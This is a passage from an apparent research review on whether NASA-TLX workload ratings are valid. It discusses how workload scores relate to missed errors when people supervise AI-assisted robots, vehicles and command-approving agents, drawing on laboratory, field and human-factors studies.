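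The NASA-TLX passed two of Babaei and colleagues' checks. Its six items were reasonably consistent with one another, and the difficulty of a memory test did not noticeably affect how people rated the typing task that followed. Everyone typed twice, once after an easy memory test and once after a hard one, and the average workload scores for typing were almost the same (49.9 and 50.6). Hart had warned that such context effects can occur, but the researchers had told people to rate only the typing, which probably helped. As Babaei and colleagues point out, a questionnaire that is not sensitive enough to detect a difference in difficulty would also pass this second check.

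There may be no way to tell whether the questionnaire failed or workload really didn't change. Hart wrote in 2006 that distinguishing the two is "almost impossible". The experiment does show that a designer can double the number of steps in a task without the increase showing up in the raw TLX score.

### Comparing people with themselves

In Babaei and colleagues' experiment, one group typed with the slow highlight and another with the fast one. Nobody rated both, so participants had no reference task, which the researchers acknowledge makes a questionnaire less likely to detect a difference. Hart and Staveland explain that people judge workload by comparing a task with similar things they have done, not against a fixed scale, and that each person picks a different comparison unless a researcher provides a common one. Someone who thinks of ordinary typing might rate either version of the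 space-bar task at 70, while someone who expected a difficult experiment might rate it at 30.

One way to picture this is to split a score into three parts:

Score = personal level + effect of the task + random variation

When the same person rates two versions of a task, subtracting one score from the other removes their personal level, which is how high they tend to rate anything. If different people rate the two versions, their personal levels stay in the comparison and can hide the effect of the task.

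Hart and Staveland's retest implies a typical error of about 10 points in the difference between one person's two scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 17 points, the equivalent figure for the difference between two random people's scores is 17 × √2, or 24 points. A study that put different people in each group would therefore need about six times as many people per group to be as precise as one that measured the same people twice. This advantage may be smaller for a single job than for the varied tasks in the retest.

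People can rate the mental demand of the same task very differently. In a small study, 32 adults with HIV performed a tracking task, and Hardy split them in half by how much mental demand they reported. The average ratings were 38 and 77, yet the two halves tracked the target about equally well. Splitting people by their ratings guarantees some gap, but 39 points is more than the difference between the easy and hard versions in Pontiggia and colleagues' review.

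Hardy suggests that the people with high ratings had to work harder to achieve the same result. They did tend to do worse when more tasks were added, but the difference was not statistically significant. They may instead have just used higher numbers for the same workload. A single rating from each person isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Most of the favorable evidence comes from people who rated more than one version. Hart and Staveland's six men did, and so did the clinicians and nearly everyone in the studies that Pontiggia and colleagues reviewed. People who try two versions can usually tell which one is meant to be harder, and they may also spread out their ratings to fit whatever range of difficulty they meet. These studies therefore probably make the questionnaire look somewhat more sensitive than it is. They are still the better guide, because comparing ratings from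 different people mixes up workload with rating habits.

For overseers, this means that a developer's score of 60 is hard to interpret by itself. It would be more informative if we knew that the same developer usually scored 35 on similar work. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) point out in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* that researchers routinely compare heart rate during a task with the same person's resting heart rate, but rarely make an equivalent correction for workload ratings. Such a correction could matter even for trivial tasks. Babaei and colleagues cite a review by Grier that found two groups of people who had only waited, with average scores of 12.0 and 14.8 rather than zero.

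### Ratings and bodily measures

Matthews and colleagues argue that the evidence doesn't support the standard view of workload as a real state that affects the whole person. On that view, ratings, bodily signals and performance on an added task should all rise and fall together. In one study they cite, workload ratings were largely independent of readings from five different bodily sensors, which were also largely independent of one another.

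They also summarize four simulation studies of jobs such as running a nuclear power plant and operating unmanned vehicles. In each study, making the job more demanding raised people's workload ratings and changed at least one bodily measure, but the pattern of bodily changes differed from job to job. Researchers usually take low variability in the time between heartbeats as a sign of high workload, yet in some cases variability rose with task demand. A rise in someone's workload rating was therefore not enough to tell how their heart or brain activity had changed.

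Other findings are more favorable. Pontiggia and colleagues report that people blinked less often during the more demanding flight-crew tasks, and that those who blinked less during the tracking task gave higher NASA-TLX ratings. Devos and colleagues found moderate correlations between NASA-TLX scores and the P300, a brain response that researchers use as an indicator of workload. Matthews and colleagues also acknowledge that some studies found agreement between ratings and bodily measures, and that the evidence may be stronger when researchers follow changes within each person. This makes sense because both kinds of measure vary between people for reasons unrelated to workload. For example, a fit person has a low heart rate, and a cautious person may give low ratings.

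When a workload rating and a bodily signal disagree, either could be wrong. Heart rate also responds to emotion and physical movement, and pupil size also responds to light. People differ in which bodily signals react to mental effort. So weak agreement shows that the measures can't replace one another, but it doesn't show which one measures workload most accurately.

Ratings have their own sources of error. Matthews and colleagues describe a driving simulator study in which people drove considerably faster when the lanes were wider. Driving faster should have taken more effort, but they rated their effort as lower. They may have been judging how difficult the road was rather than how hard they were working. Moments of unusually high demand can also dominate the memory of a long task, so a developer who spent two hours on routine approvals and five minutes on an alarming one might mostly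 be rating the five minutes.

Matthews and colleagues doubt that better instruments would resolve the disagreement. They suggest that a workload rating is a self-judgment that depends on goals and feelings as well as on how hard the brain is working. At work, a moderate rating can mean "I am fulfilling my duties", while a low one can mean "I am goofing off my job". If so, an overseer's rating could change with their attitude to the job even if the work stayed the same. This could also help explain why they found only patchy correlations between ratings and performance in their own data.

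### Overlap among the six ratings

The six ratings tend to rise and fall together, although each is meant to cover a different aspect of workload. In Hart and Staveland's validation study, effort correlated .76 with mental demand and .69 with frustration. Performance was less strongly related to the other five ratings, with correlations of .27 to .57.

Babaei and colleagues found even more overlap. They calculated a variance inflation factor for each rating, which measures how well the other ratings predict it. A factor of 1 means they can't predict it at all, and the researchers took anything above 3.3 as a sign of too much overlap. The average for the NASA-TLX was 8.36, which would mean that the other ratings accounted for about 88% of the variation in a typical rating.

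That is probably too high. Babaei and colleagues also report an internal consistency of .74 for the six items, where 1 would mean that the items rise and fall in perfect step. This implies an average correlation of only about .32 between items, and it is hard to see how items so loosely related could predict one another so well. The overlap is real, since Hart and Staveland found it too, but their correlations are a safer guide to its size.

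Hart thought the ratings overlap because they all measure "some aspect of the same underlying entity". This is a reasonable reading, and it supports averaging the ratings into one score. But people could also form a general impression that a task was hard and mark every scale accordingly, which would produce much the same correlations.

The overlap between effort and mental demand limits what the separate ratings can reveal about oversight. If effort nearly always moves with mental demand, a drop in effort alone may not stand out. A correlation of .76 leaves roughly 40% of the variation in effort unexplained by mental demand, so the two ratings can diverge somewhat. But a study of six men doing laboratory tasks can't show whether they diverge when an overseer stops checking.

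### Why so many people use it

The NASA-TLX dominates the field despite this mixed record. Hart and Staveland's chapter had more than 19,000 citations when Babaei and colleagues wrote their review. They found 270 papers from the CHI conference between 2011 and 2020 that measured workload, and only two used anything other than the NASA-TLX.

Joost de Winter argued in 2014 that this popularity may have little to do with how well the questionnaire works. In his account, which Babaei and colleagues and Matthews and colleagues both describe, the NASA name helped the questionnaire reach a wide audience early on, and researchers then chose it because others had. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. De Winter's explanation is plausible, and it means that widespread use isn't evidence for or against the questionnaire's validity. A good questionnaire could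 also have spread this way, so the studies of its sensitivity have to be judged on their own merits.

De Winter went further and questioned whether workload exists for the questionnaire to measure. Researchers don't agree on what workload is, and Babaei and colleagues cite a review that found 68 definitions. Hart and Staveland treat it as the toll on a person of reaching a level of performance, while others define it as the share of a person's mental resources that a task uses. An overseer who has plenty of spare capacity but hates the work might have a high workload on the first definition and a low one on the second. Measures of workload may therefore disagree because they were designed to measure different things.

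Other researchers have objected to parts of this critique. De Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, agree that mental workload has no physical unit, but compare it to the difficulty of lifting an object, which depends on a person's fitness and training even though the force required is the same for everyone. They recommend combining ratings with performance and physiological measures. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) responds to a later paper by de Winter and Eisma and argues that calling the NASA-TLX invalid ignores extensive research on how workload measures differ.

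### Useful without a single underlying quantity

De Winter did not conclude that people should stop using the questionnaire. Matthews and colleagues, including de Winter, explain the reasoning with a distinction from the statistician David Hand. *Representational* measurement assigns numbers to a property that exists independently, as a scale does with mass. *Operational* measurement only requires a fixed procedure that produces useful numbers. On the operational view, workload is whatever researchers calculate from people's marks on the NASA-TLX form, and the score is worth collecting if it predicts something people care about.

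Matthews and colleagues give the example of a quality-of-life questionnaire that asks about health, social support and satisfaction with work. The answers need not reflect a single underlying quantity, but their total might still predict a person's risk of suicide. Similarly, a NASA-TLX score might mix mental demand, annoyance and self-criticism and still be useful to someone designing a control room.

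This is a good answer to the complaint that ratings don't match heart rate. It doesn't help with results like the typing experiment, because a score that stays flat when a task changes can't predict the effects of the change. It also means that the case for the questionnaire depends on its intended use. Matthews and colleagues note that, under current standards for psychological tests, validity is also judged for a particular use rather than for the test in general.

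Workload measures do fairly well by this standard in aircraft design, where Matthews and colleagues cite cases of the measures leading to better systems. They say that to treat a score as the point where performance becomes unsafe, researchers would have to show that it predicts performance in that particular kind of work, that people's wish to look good doesn't distort it, and that acting on it makes the work safer.

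## What do the scores show when people control machines through AI?

People usually report less workload when AI takes over the detailed control of a robot or vehicle, and they often finish faster. These results show that the machine has become easier to operate, but rarely whether people would catch the AI's mistakes. In most experiments, the AI made few mistakes, the mistakes were obvious, or the researchers did not count how many went unnoticed.

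Someone moving a robot arm with a joystick makes many small corrections and sees the effect of each one. In an AI-mediated control interface, the person chooses a goal, such as picking up a particular rock, and software works out the movements. The software may also infer the goal from speech, a glance or a brain signal, divide work among several machines, or point out things the person is looking for. The person confirms the plan, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong.

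Joystick control is constant, partly physical work, so removing it should lower the ratings for physical demand and effort, and therefore the total score. The result is more informative when the total doesn't fall, or when it falls even though some part of the job is going worse.

### Handing over the movements

Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, had 24 people herd a simulated flock of 25 into a pen in virtual reality. People couldn't command the flock directly, so they used a robot helper that the flock fled from, as sheep flee from a dog. In one condition, they drove the helper with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons for a few set commands, such as circling the flock to the left or driving it toward the pen, and software steered the helper. The software followed fixed geometric rules, so it counts as AI only in a loose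 sense.

In 90 seconds, people herded an average of 20 flock members into the pen with the commands and 10 with the joystick. Their mean raw TLX score on a 21-point scale was 9.66 with the commands and 11.87 with the joystick, a difference equivalent to about 11 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers did not count how often the software steered badly, though one participant complained that the helper sometimes circled too tightly. People could watch the flock and change the command at any moment, so bad steering would have been hard to overlook.

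Yadav and colleagues also varied how closely the flock kept together. A loose flock reduced the number penned about as much as the joystick did, judging by the reported effect sizes, but workload ratings did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that short, game-like trials may compress people's ratings. Anyone relying on the workload scores would have seen the benefit of the commands but missed the harm done by the loose flock.

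*Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for robot arms. Sixteen people moved rocks on a simulated Moon using either a joystick or gaze control. With gaze control, they looked at a rock and pressed a button to confirm, and the arm picked it up. They chose where to put it in the same way. The average time per rock fell from 47.7 seconds with the joystick to 18.4 with gaze control, and the raw TLX score fell from 32.5 to 18.3.

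When the target was a platform 30 centimeters wide, every rock landed on it under both kinds of control. When it was a 10-centimeter square, people missed with 9 of 144 rocks using the joystick and 18 of 144 using gaze control. They could adjust the arm with the joystick until they let go of the rock, but small errors in the eye tracker or the arm's movement went uncorrected under gaze control. The software took each rock's exact position from the simulator, so the experiment did not test what people would do if the software misidentified a rock.

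The control with the lower workload score had twice as many failures on the precise part of the job. He and colleagues collected only one set of ratings for each kind of control, after all 12 trials, so the scores don't show how the precise placements felt. A slight majority of people preferred the joystick for precise placement, so they had apparently noticed a drawback that the average score did not show.

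Other studies also report large reductions. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), ten people drilled with a construction robot, and their mean raw TLX fell from 61.7 under remote control to 32.9 in a semi-automatic mode. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm with 12 of its intended users. When the arm's camera and software helped them get a drink and make popcorn, they reported less workload, finished faster and succeeded more often.

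Even so, some of the wheelchair users did not prefer the assisted mode, and ten of the 24 people in the herding experiment preferred the joystick. One said they liked having control at all times. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) point out that highly automated systems can reduce users' sense of empowerment. The NASA-TLX has no item about control, so an interface can score better even if it takes away control that people value.

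### Help that left workload unchanged

The largest of these studies is Stevenson (2025), *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives*, in which 240 people worked in teams of six. Each team drove a convoy of three simulated cars, with a driver and a lookout in each, and searched for targets such as particular vehicles or pedestrians. The lookouts also had to watch a stream of shapes on a tablet and tap when one matched a description. Every team completed four 16-minute drives: one without help, one with AI flagging targets, one with the cars driving themselves, and one with both.

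The study used a 2014 revision of the questionnaire by Sellers and colleagues. Like the version that Helton and colleagues tested, it asks about emotional demand and the demand of monitoring one's own performance instead of frustration and performance. Averaging the six ratings for each group gives these scores out of 100:

| | No help | AI flags targets | Automated driving | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
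| Drivers | 41 | 40 | 31 | 33 |
| Lookouts | 48 | 49 | 48 | 49 |

Automated driving made the drivers' work less demanding but not the lookouts', which makes sense because the lookouts weren't driving. Flagging targets didn't help the lookouts either, which is more surprising. But only the lookout in the lead car received the alerts, so an average over three lookouts could hide a small benefit to one. That lookout also had to find and tap each target on the screen whether or not the AI had flagged it, and new shapes kept appearing, so the AI had taken over only a small part of a busy job.

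Stevenson argues that automation shifted more of the burden onto the lookouts. The scores don't support this, because the lookouts' ratings barely moved.

The drivers' lower scores may not be good news. They had instructions to stay attentive in case they needed to take back control, and everyone on the team was supposed to look for targets. Yet when the cars drove themselves, the drivers' rating for the demand of monitoring their own performance fell from 58 to 39. Stevenson takes this as a sign that they were less involved in the search. If so, their workload fell partly because they neglected a job they still had. This can't be checked because the study reports no failures of the automated driving, no accuracy figure for the target detector and no count of targets found.

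AI help can also make one part of a task easier and another more annoying. Surgeons who operate with the da Vinci robot normally use the same hand controls for the camera and the instruments, and press a pedal to switch between them. In *Speech-mediated manipulation of da Vinci surgical system for continuous surgical flow* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2024), 20 surgeons and 18 novices moved the camera by voice on a research version of the robot. Voice control cut the surgeons' average time on a line-following task from 133 seconds to 70, and the novices' from 149 to 86.

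The raw TLX fell from 45.1 to 40.8 for surgeons and from 48.2 to 40.3 for novices, but neither change was statistically significant. Physical demand and effort fell significantly in both groups. The surgeons' frustration rose from 33 to 47, and they rated their own performance as worse, although these two changes could be due to chance. The speech recognizer missed or misunderstood 12% of all commands, which may well have frustrated people trying to steer a camera. In the surgeons' overall score, the higher frustration partly offset the lower physical demand and effort.

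This result doesn't prove that voice control leaves workload unchanged. Everyone tried both methods, but Kim and colleagues analyzed the scores as if they came from separate groups. A paired analysis, which has the advantage of comparing people with themselves, might have found a significant reduction.

People may also need time to get used to new kinds of assistance. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people who controlled two robot arms without help initially reported less mental and physical workload than people who had either of two forms of assistance. The paper suggests that working with an active assistant causes friction until people learn when it will take over. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), people controlled a robot at home with signals from their muscles. By the last day, they were faster with shared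 control than with manual control, but their workload was about the same.

### When the AI got things wrong

In *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation*, seven volunteers told a pair of robot arms which parts to remove from an object, and language models planned the work. The plans were right for all 14 actions. The volunteers' mean workload score was 15 out of 100, about the same as that of a group in Grier's review that had only waited. The system was evidently easy to use when it worked. But there were no errors to catch, so the volunteers could have given the same ratings whether they were checking carefully or daydreaming.

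*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because its AI often failed. The AI was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Seventeen novices had to tidy a table by opening a drawer, putting a grape in it and moving several other objects into place. They did this with a joystick, with spoken instructions to the AI, and in a shared mode that combined the two. In the shared mode, the AI moved the robot arm toward an object and then handed over control for gripping or releasing it. People could also take over at any other time.

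The novices completed 96.3% of the subtasks with the joystick and 91.3% in the shared mode, while the AI working from spoken instructions completed 13.7%. They rated the shared mode as less mentally and physically demanding than the joystick. They also rated it as quicker, although it took 19 seconds longer on average. Their mistake about speed is a reason to be cautious about treating their other impressions as facts about performance.

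People found the shared mode easier than the joystick but trusted it less, so lower workload need not go with greater trust. Physical demand was lowest and frustration highest when the AI worked from spoken instructions. Song and colleagues analyzed each of the six ratings separately; an average would have obscured these opposite changes.

The novices clearly corrected many of the AI's mistakes, since the shared mode succeeded much more often than the AI alone. But these mistakes were easy to see. In one case the model lost sight of a cup and tried to drop a pen in the wrong place, and the user guided the arm to the cup. The system also requested takeovers through alerts on the screen and the joystick. By contrast, a developer approving an agent's commands gets the same prompt whether a command is harmless or dangerous. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about errors that people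 have to find without a cue. Song and colleagues also did not count the mistakes that went uncorrected.

The closest match to checking an AI's recommendations is a Tsinghua University study, *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Students in the study worked with two simulated agents. One recommended which unmanned vehicle to send on a task. Its calculations were reliable, but the students sometimes received newer information that made a different vehicle the better choice. The other agent kept a ship on course, and students used four readings to decide whether to leave the agent alone, watch it more closely or take over.

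In the first experiment, 12 students dealt with the agents either one at a time or two at once, with the same total number of tasks. The mean NASA-TLX score rose from 39.8 with one agent to 48.3 with two. The students also reported knowing less about what was going on with two. The researchers did not report accuracy for this experiment, so we don't know whether the students made more mistakes with two agents.

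In the second experiment, 22 students used two versions of each agent. The basic version showed a recommendation or an abnormal reading. The more transparent version also showed the calculations behind the recommendation, or an analysis of the readings. Transparency lowered the mean workload score from about 42 to 36 and raised accuracy from about 75% to 82%.

Workload scores and errors fell together, as you would want if workload were to serve as a safety signal. But the transparent version also did some of the students' arithmetic for them, which could explain both changes. The accuracy figure covers every decision, including those in which the agent's recommendation was still right, so it isn't a miss rate. Both results are group averages, and Xu and colleagues did not report whether the students who felt the most workload also made the most errors.

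### Who gets the credit?

If an AI does most of the work, it isn't clear whether people should base their performance rating on their own contribution or on the result.

*An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which people looked at an object, such as a mug, and imagined moving their left or right arm to choose between "place" and "use". A vision-language-action model controlled the robot arm. The 18 healthy participants had no other interface to compare it with. The robot succeeded in 144 of 146 attempts. The software that read their brain signals was less reliable, averaging 86% accuracy in use. However, it displayed each command for five seconds, and people could reverse a wrong one by looking away.

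People gave performance the best of their six ratings. Zhang and colleagues took this to mean that participants felt they had performed well. The rating was fair, since participants had achieved their goals. But most of the skill was in the robot's movements, and the rating can't separate that skill from how well people chose commands or caught wrong ones.

The AI's failures can likewise lower people's ratings of their own performance. In the table-tidying experiment, people rated their performance as worst when the AI was working from spoken instructions, although they could do little to prevent its mistakes. In the lunar experiment, people rated their performance as better with gaze control than with the joystick, even though failures on the precise task doubled. They may reasonably have given more weight to the faster times.

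The raw TLX includes the performance rating, so the AI's success can lower the score without making the work easier. This is a particular problem in oversight because an AI looks successful when its mistakes go unnoticed. An overseer who misses an error may report a lower workload than one who spots it, has to fix it and gets annoyed.

Changes to the wording can add to the confusion. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a study of people working with machine teammates, participants rated how successful they were on a 7-point scale from "very low" to "very high". People who felt successful would mark the high end, so success would raise the workload score unless the researchers reversed the answers before averaging. The revised questionnaire in the convoy study avoids both problems because it has no performance rating, but it doesn't record whether people think they did well.

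### Mixed scales, short trials and small samples

Scores from these studies are hard to compare because the studies used different scales. The herding experiment used a 21-point scale, the brain-signal study a scale from 0 to 5, and the home study of people with quadriplegia a 7-point scale. On a scale of 0 to 100, the herding score of 9.66 would be about 43 if the researchers numbered the 21 points from one, or 48 if they numbered them from zero. Either is higher than the 15 for commanding robots through language models.

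Most of the tests were also short. Ninety seconds of herding or a few minutes of tidying leaves little time for boredom or fatigue, which are major concerns when people monitor automation for hours. A short test can make assistance look worse if people are still learning to use it, or better if the novelty keeps them alert. Many of the researchers were testing interfaces they had built themselves, and participants could usually tell which one was new. Asking for ratings more often would show how workload changes over time but would interrupt the work. *Predicting Subjective Usability from Kinematic Data in IMU-Based Robotic Teleoperation* explores predicting the ratings from operators' movements instead.

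Apart from the convoy study, the samples ranged from 7 to 38 people. Samples this small can be enough to detect a large change in workload, but they leave its size uncertain. In the lunar experiment, which had 16 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in workload score was 4 to 24 points.

Samples this small are much less useful for measuring missed errors. If 16 people each encountered one AI mistake and four missed it, the observed miss rate would be 25%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 52%. The same result could come from an interface with which people miss one error in 14 or one with which they miss half.

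## Why can workload ratings and error rates move apart?

Workload ratings and error rates can move apart because they depend on different things. A rating mostly reflects how much effort a person put in and how much they had to keep in mind. The number of errors also depends on whether the effort helped, whether two tasks interfered with each other, and whether the person had the information they needed. Many studies of AI-mediated control report workload but not missed errors, and a lower workload score is often not a reason to expect fewer missed errors.

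### The possible combinations

Workload and performance can each rise, fall or stay the same, which makes nine combinations. *The Workload and Performance Relationship in the Real World* (Oron-Gilad, Szalma and colleagues, 2008) sets them out in a grid adapted from earlier work by Parasuraman and Hancock. *Whither Workload?* (Hancock, 2017) and a later paper by Hancock and Matthews sort them into associations, insensitivities and dissociations, or the "AIDs" of workload.

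An *association* is what most people would expect: workload rises as performance worsens, or falls as it improves. In an *insensitivity*, one of the two changes and the other doesn't. In a *dissociation*, people do better but feel more loaded, or do worse but feel less loaded. All of these could happen to a developer who approves an AI agent's commands:

| Workload | Performance | Pattern | Example |
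|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Worsens | Association | Commands arrive faster, and the developer feels rushed and misses more dangerous ones |
| Falls | Improves | Association | A clearer display makes dangerous commands easier to spot |
| Rises | Stays the same | Insensitivity | Commands get longer, and the developer works harder to catch the same share |
| Falls | Stays the same | Insensitivity | A tidier screen is more pleasant to use but doesn't help the developer catch anything |
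| Stays the same | Worsens | Insensitivity | The agent starts running scripts whose contents the developer can't see |
| Stays the same | Improves | Insensitivity | With practice, the developer learns to recognize dangerous commands at a glance |
| Rises | Improves | Dissociation | After a colleague loses a database, the developer starts reading every command |
| Falls | Worsens | Dissociation | The developer stops reading and clicks "approve" |

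In the ninth combination, neither changes. The developer who stops reading is the most worrying case, because the workload score improves while the miss rate rises.

Oron-Gilad and colleagues point out that workload ratings would have little value if they always followed performance. They studied police firearms training, where an instructor can count the hits. But the errors that overseers of AI systems miss usually go uncounted, so ratings that reliably tracked those misses would be very useful.

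Researchers usually call a result an insensitivity when they find no statistically significant change, so some reported insensitivities may be changes too small for the study to detect. Dissociations are harder to explain this way.

### Yeh and Wickens's theory

Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*, a report for NASA, tried to predict when ratings and performance would separate. They started from Wickens's multiple resources model, in which people have several limited supplies of mental capacity, or *resources*, rather than a single one. Perceiving and thinking use a different supply from responding, seeing uses a different one from hearing, and spatial tasks use a different one from verbal tasks. Two tasks interfere most when they need the same supply. A developer who is reading commands can probably also listen for an alarm,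 but would struggle to read email.

The later journal version, Wickens and Yeh (1988), in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, says that performance depends on three things:

- how many resources a person invests in the task;
- how efficiently those resources produce results;
- how much the person's tasks compete for the same resources.

Workload ratings have a narrower basis than error rates. Yeh and Wickens drew on Ericsson and Simon's argument that people can describe only what has passed through working memory, the small amount of information they are holding in mind. People can tell that they were busy and had a lot to remember, but they are much worse at telling whether two tasks were competing for the same resource. Yeh and Wickens therefore expected ratings to rise with the total resources a person invested and the demands on working memory.

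The theory predicts that ratings and performance will separate in several situations:

- *Trying harder.* Investing more resources improves performance but also raises the rating.
- *Juggling tasks.* Coordinating two tasks takes up working memory, even if both are easy and they hardly interfere. The rating rises by more than the loss in performance would suggest.
- *Competing tasks.* If two tasks need the same resource, performance drops sharply. The person's total investment is about the same as for two tasks that don't compete, so the rating changes little.

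They also predicted that the demands of perceiving and thinking would count for more in ratings than the demands of responding.

### Two easy tasks and one hard one

Yeh and Wickens tested the theory in three experiments at the University of Illinois, with 15, 15 and 14 students. In the tracking task, students used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor on target. In the memory task, they memorized one or more short strings, such as "A26", and then judged whether each item shown was in the memorized set. They did these tasks separately and together, in easy and hard versions. The experiments came before the NASA-TLX, so students instead rated each task's overall workload against a standard task, giving twice the standard's number to a task that felt twice as demanding.

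These are some of the averages from the second experiment, in which easy tracking was the standard:

| Task | Tracking error | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tracking | .169 | 1.00 |
| Easy tracking plus a memory task | .209 | 2.18 |
| Tracking a faster cursor | .311 | 1.76 |
| Tracking with a joystick that controls acceleration | .398 | 2.48 |
| The same, with a marker predicting where the cursor will go | .252 | 2.11 |

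Students tracked more accurately when they combined easy tracking with the memory task than when they tracked the faster cursor alone, but they rated the combination as more demanding. Yeh and Wickens attribute the higher rating to the work of coordinating two tasks. Someone doing both has to keep deciding which one needs attention, and this takes up working memory even when neither task is difficult.

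A slower cursor is easier to follow, so part of the difference in tracking error comes from the tasks themselves rather than from how well the students coped. The result is a good reason not to choose between two jobs by workload score alone, but it doesn't show that people's ratings fall when they start doing the same job badly.

Yeh and Wickens also used "dissociation" more loosely than Hancock did. They counted any change that affected performance and ratings to significantly different degrees, even if both got better or both got worse. The three experiments allow seven comparisons between a hard tracking task and an easy tracking task combined with a memory task. Tracking error was lower in the combined task every time. Workload was clearly higher in the combined task in only one comparison, the one with the faster cursor in the table, and was lower or nearly the same in the others.

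Similarly, the predictor marker cut tracking error by 37% but workload by only 15%. Yeh and Wickens warn that a designer who relied on ratings might abandon such displays. But the students' ratings still favored the marker, even though they understated how much it helped, so a designer using either measure would have made the right choice in this experiment.

In the first experiment, Yeh and Wickens marked an acceptable range around the target and played an unpleasant tone whenever the cursor left it. Narrowing the range produced a dissociation in the strict sense, because tracking error fell from .259 to .225 while workload, rated against an easy memory task, rose from 1.72 to 2.49. Yeh and Wickens attribute both changes to greater effort, but annoyance at the tone may also have raised the ratings.

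They scored each comparison in three ways and counted how often the result was statistically significant in the predicted direction. This happened in 26 of 30 tests of the prediction about juggling tasks, 7 of 9 tests of the one about trying harder, and 15 of 36 tests of the one about competing tasks. None of the tests about competing tasks was significant in the opposite direction. The tests aren't independent, because they scored the same data three times.

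Only 2 of 12 tests supported the prediction about perceiving and responding, and 5 found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Yeh and Wickens concluded that people may notice the demands of responding as much as those of perceiving and thinking, perhaps because responses also pass through working memory. The parts of the theory about effort and coordination are therefore better supported than its account of which demands people notice.

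If these results carry over to oversight, someone who supervises two slow agents might report more workload than someone who supervises one fast agent, and still catch more errors. An employer who chose the arrangement with the lower workload score could then choose the one in which supervisors miss more errors. The experiment used cursors and letter strings, which are very different from oversight work, but the reasoning about coordination should apply to any job that involves switching between tasks.

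### Trying harder, giving up and not having the facts

Like the tone, a bonus can improve performance while raising workload ratings. Vidulich and Wickens (1983), in *Processing Phenomena and the Dissociation between Subjective and Objective Workload Measures*, had people search for target letters on a screen, sometimes while also tracking a cursor. On some trials, people could earn a bonus for reaching a level of performance that was above their own average but achievable. When a bonus was available, they performed better and rated the workload higher. A company that starts rewarding reviewers for the errors they catch should therefore expect workload scores to rise, and shouldn't take the rise as a sign of trouble.

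Extra effort can also hide a problem by keeping performance steady as a job gets harder. Hancock and Warm's model of stress, which Oron-Gilad and colleagues used for their predictions, describes the order in which several combinations of workload and performance occur. As demand rises, people at first compensate, so workload goes up while performance holds. When they can no longer compensate, performance starts to drop. Workload then levels off at its maximum while performance keeps dropping, and finally both fall. If oversight works like this, a developer's score might rise before the misses do, as a safety signal should. But the score would fall again in the final stage, as performance collapses, and a supervisor who saw only that fall might think the job had become easier.

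One reason workload falls late is that people lower their standards. Yeh and Wickens cite a 1978 thesis by Tulga on people who had to manage many tasks at once. When the tasks became too much to handle, people settled for a lower standard, performed worse and felt less loaded. A developer with more permission prompts than anyone could read is in a similar position.

People who lower their standards don't always rate the task as less demanding, though. In the tracking experiment, some students did worse with the narrow range than with a wider one, and Yeh and Wickens believe they had given up trying to stay inside the narrow one. These students still rated the narrow range as more demanding. They could tell from the tone that they were failing, and Yeh and Wickens suggest that frustration kept their ratings up. A developer who gives up on reading commands usually gets no such reminder, so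 Tulga's result may be a better guide to how that developer would rate the work.

Extra effort doesn't improve performance when the person lacks the information to do the task. Psychologists call such a task *data-limited*, as opposed to *resource-limited*. Suppose an agent asks to run a script called "cleanup", and the prompt doesn't show what the script deletes. A conscientious developer might study the prompt for five minutes and a careless one for two seconds, but both would be guessing. The conscientious developer would have a much higher workload without being more likely to catch a dangerous script. Matthews and colleagues note that workload and performance can also diverge when a task is so easy that nearly everyone does it well, or so hard that nearly everyone fails. They are most likely to move together at moderate difficulty.

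Automatic skills can improve performance without changing workload ratings. In some of Vidulich and Wickens's trials, the target letters were always the same, so people could learn to spot them without thinking. In others, a letter could be a target on one trial and a distraction on the next. People performed better with the fixed targets when they also had to track a cursor, but their workload ratings did not reflect this advantage. An experienced reviewer might similarly become much better at spotting a familiar kind of error without reporting that the work had become easier.

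Vidulich and Wickens also found that people rated a slower version of the search task as less demanding but performed worse on it. This suggests that slowing the flow of work, an obvious way to relieve an overloaded overseer, could lower workload ratings while making performance worse. People's attention may have wandered because little was happening, which is a common problem in monitoring jobs. Matthews and colleagues report that workload and performance sometimes rise together in tasks that resemble engaging video games, because people enjoy the challenge and put in more effort.

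### A field test with police officers

Oron-Gilad and colleagues looked for these patterns outside the laboratory. They collected raw TLX ratings from 62 police officers in the southeastern United States during a night shooting exercise. The officers' own instructors had designed its four tasks:

| Task | Shots on target | Raw TLX |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: shooting at a paper silhouette in near darkness | 76% | 43 |
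| Flashlight: shooting while holding a flashlight and changing position | 66% | 49 |
| Barrel: running between five barrels and shooting at a target from each | 58% | 61 |
| Metal: hitting metal targets of whatever color the instructor called out | 62% | 57 |

Accuracy fell and workload rose from the warm-up to the flashlight task to the barrel task, which is an association. Workload was 8 points higher in the metal task than in the flashlight task, but accuracy was not significantly different. Oron-Gilad and colleagues call this an insensitivity and suggest that the officers kept up their accuracy by trying harder. The difference of four percentage points in accuracy could also be a real decline that 62 officers were too few to confirm.

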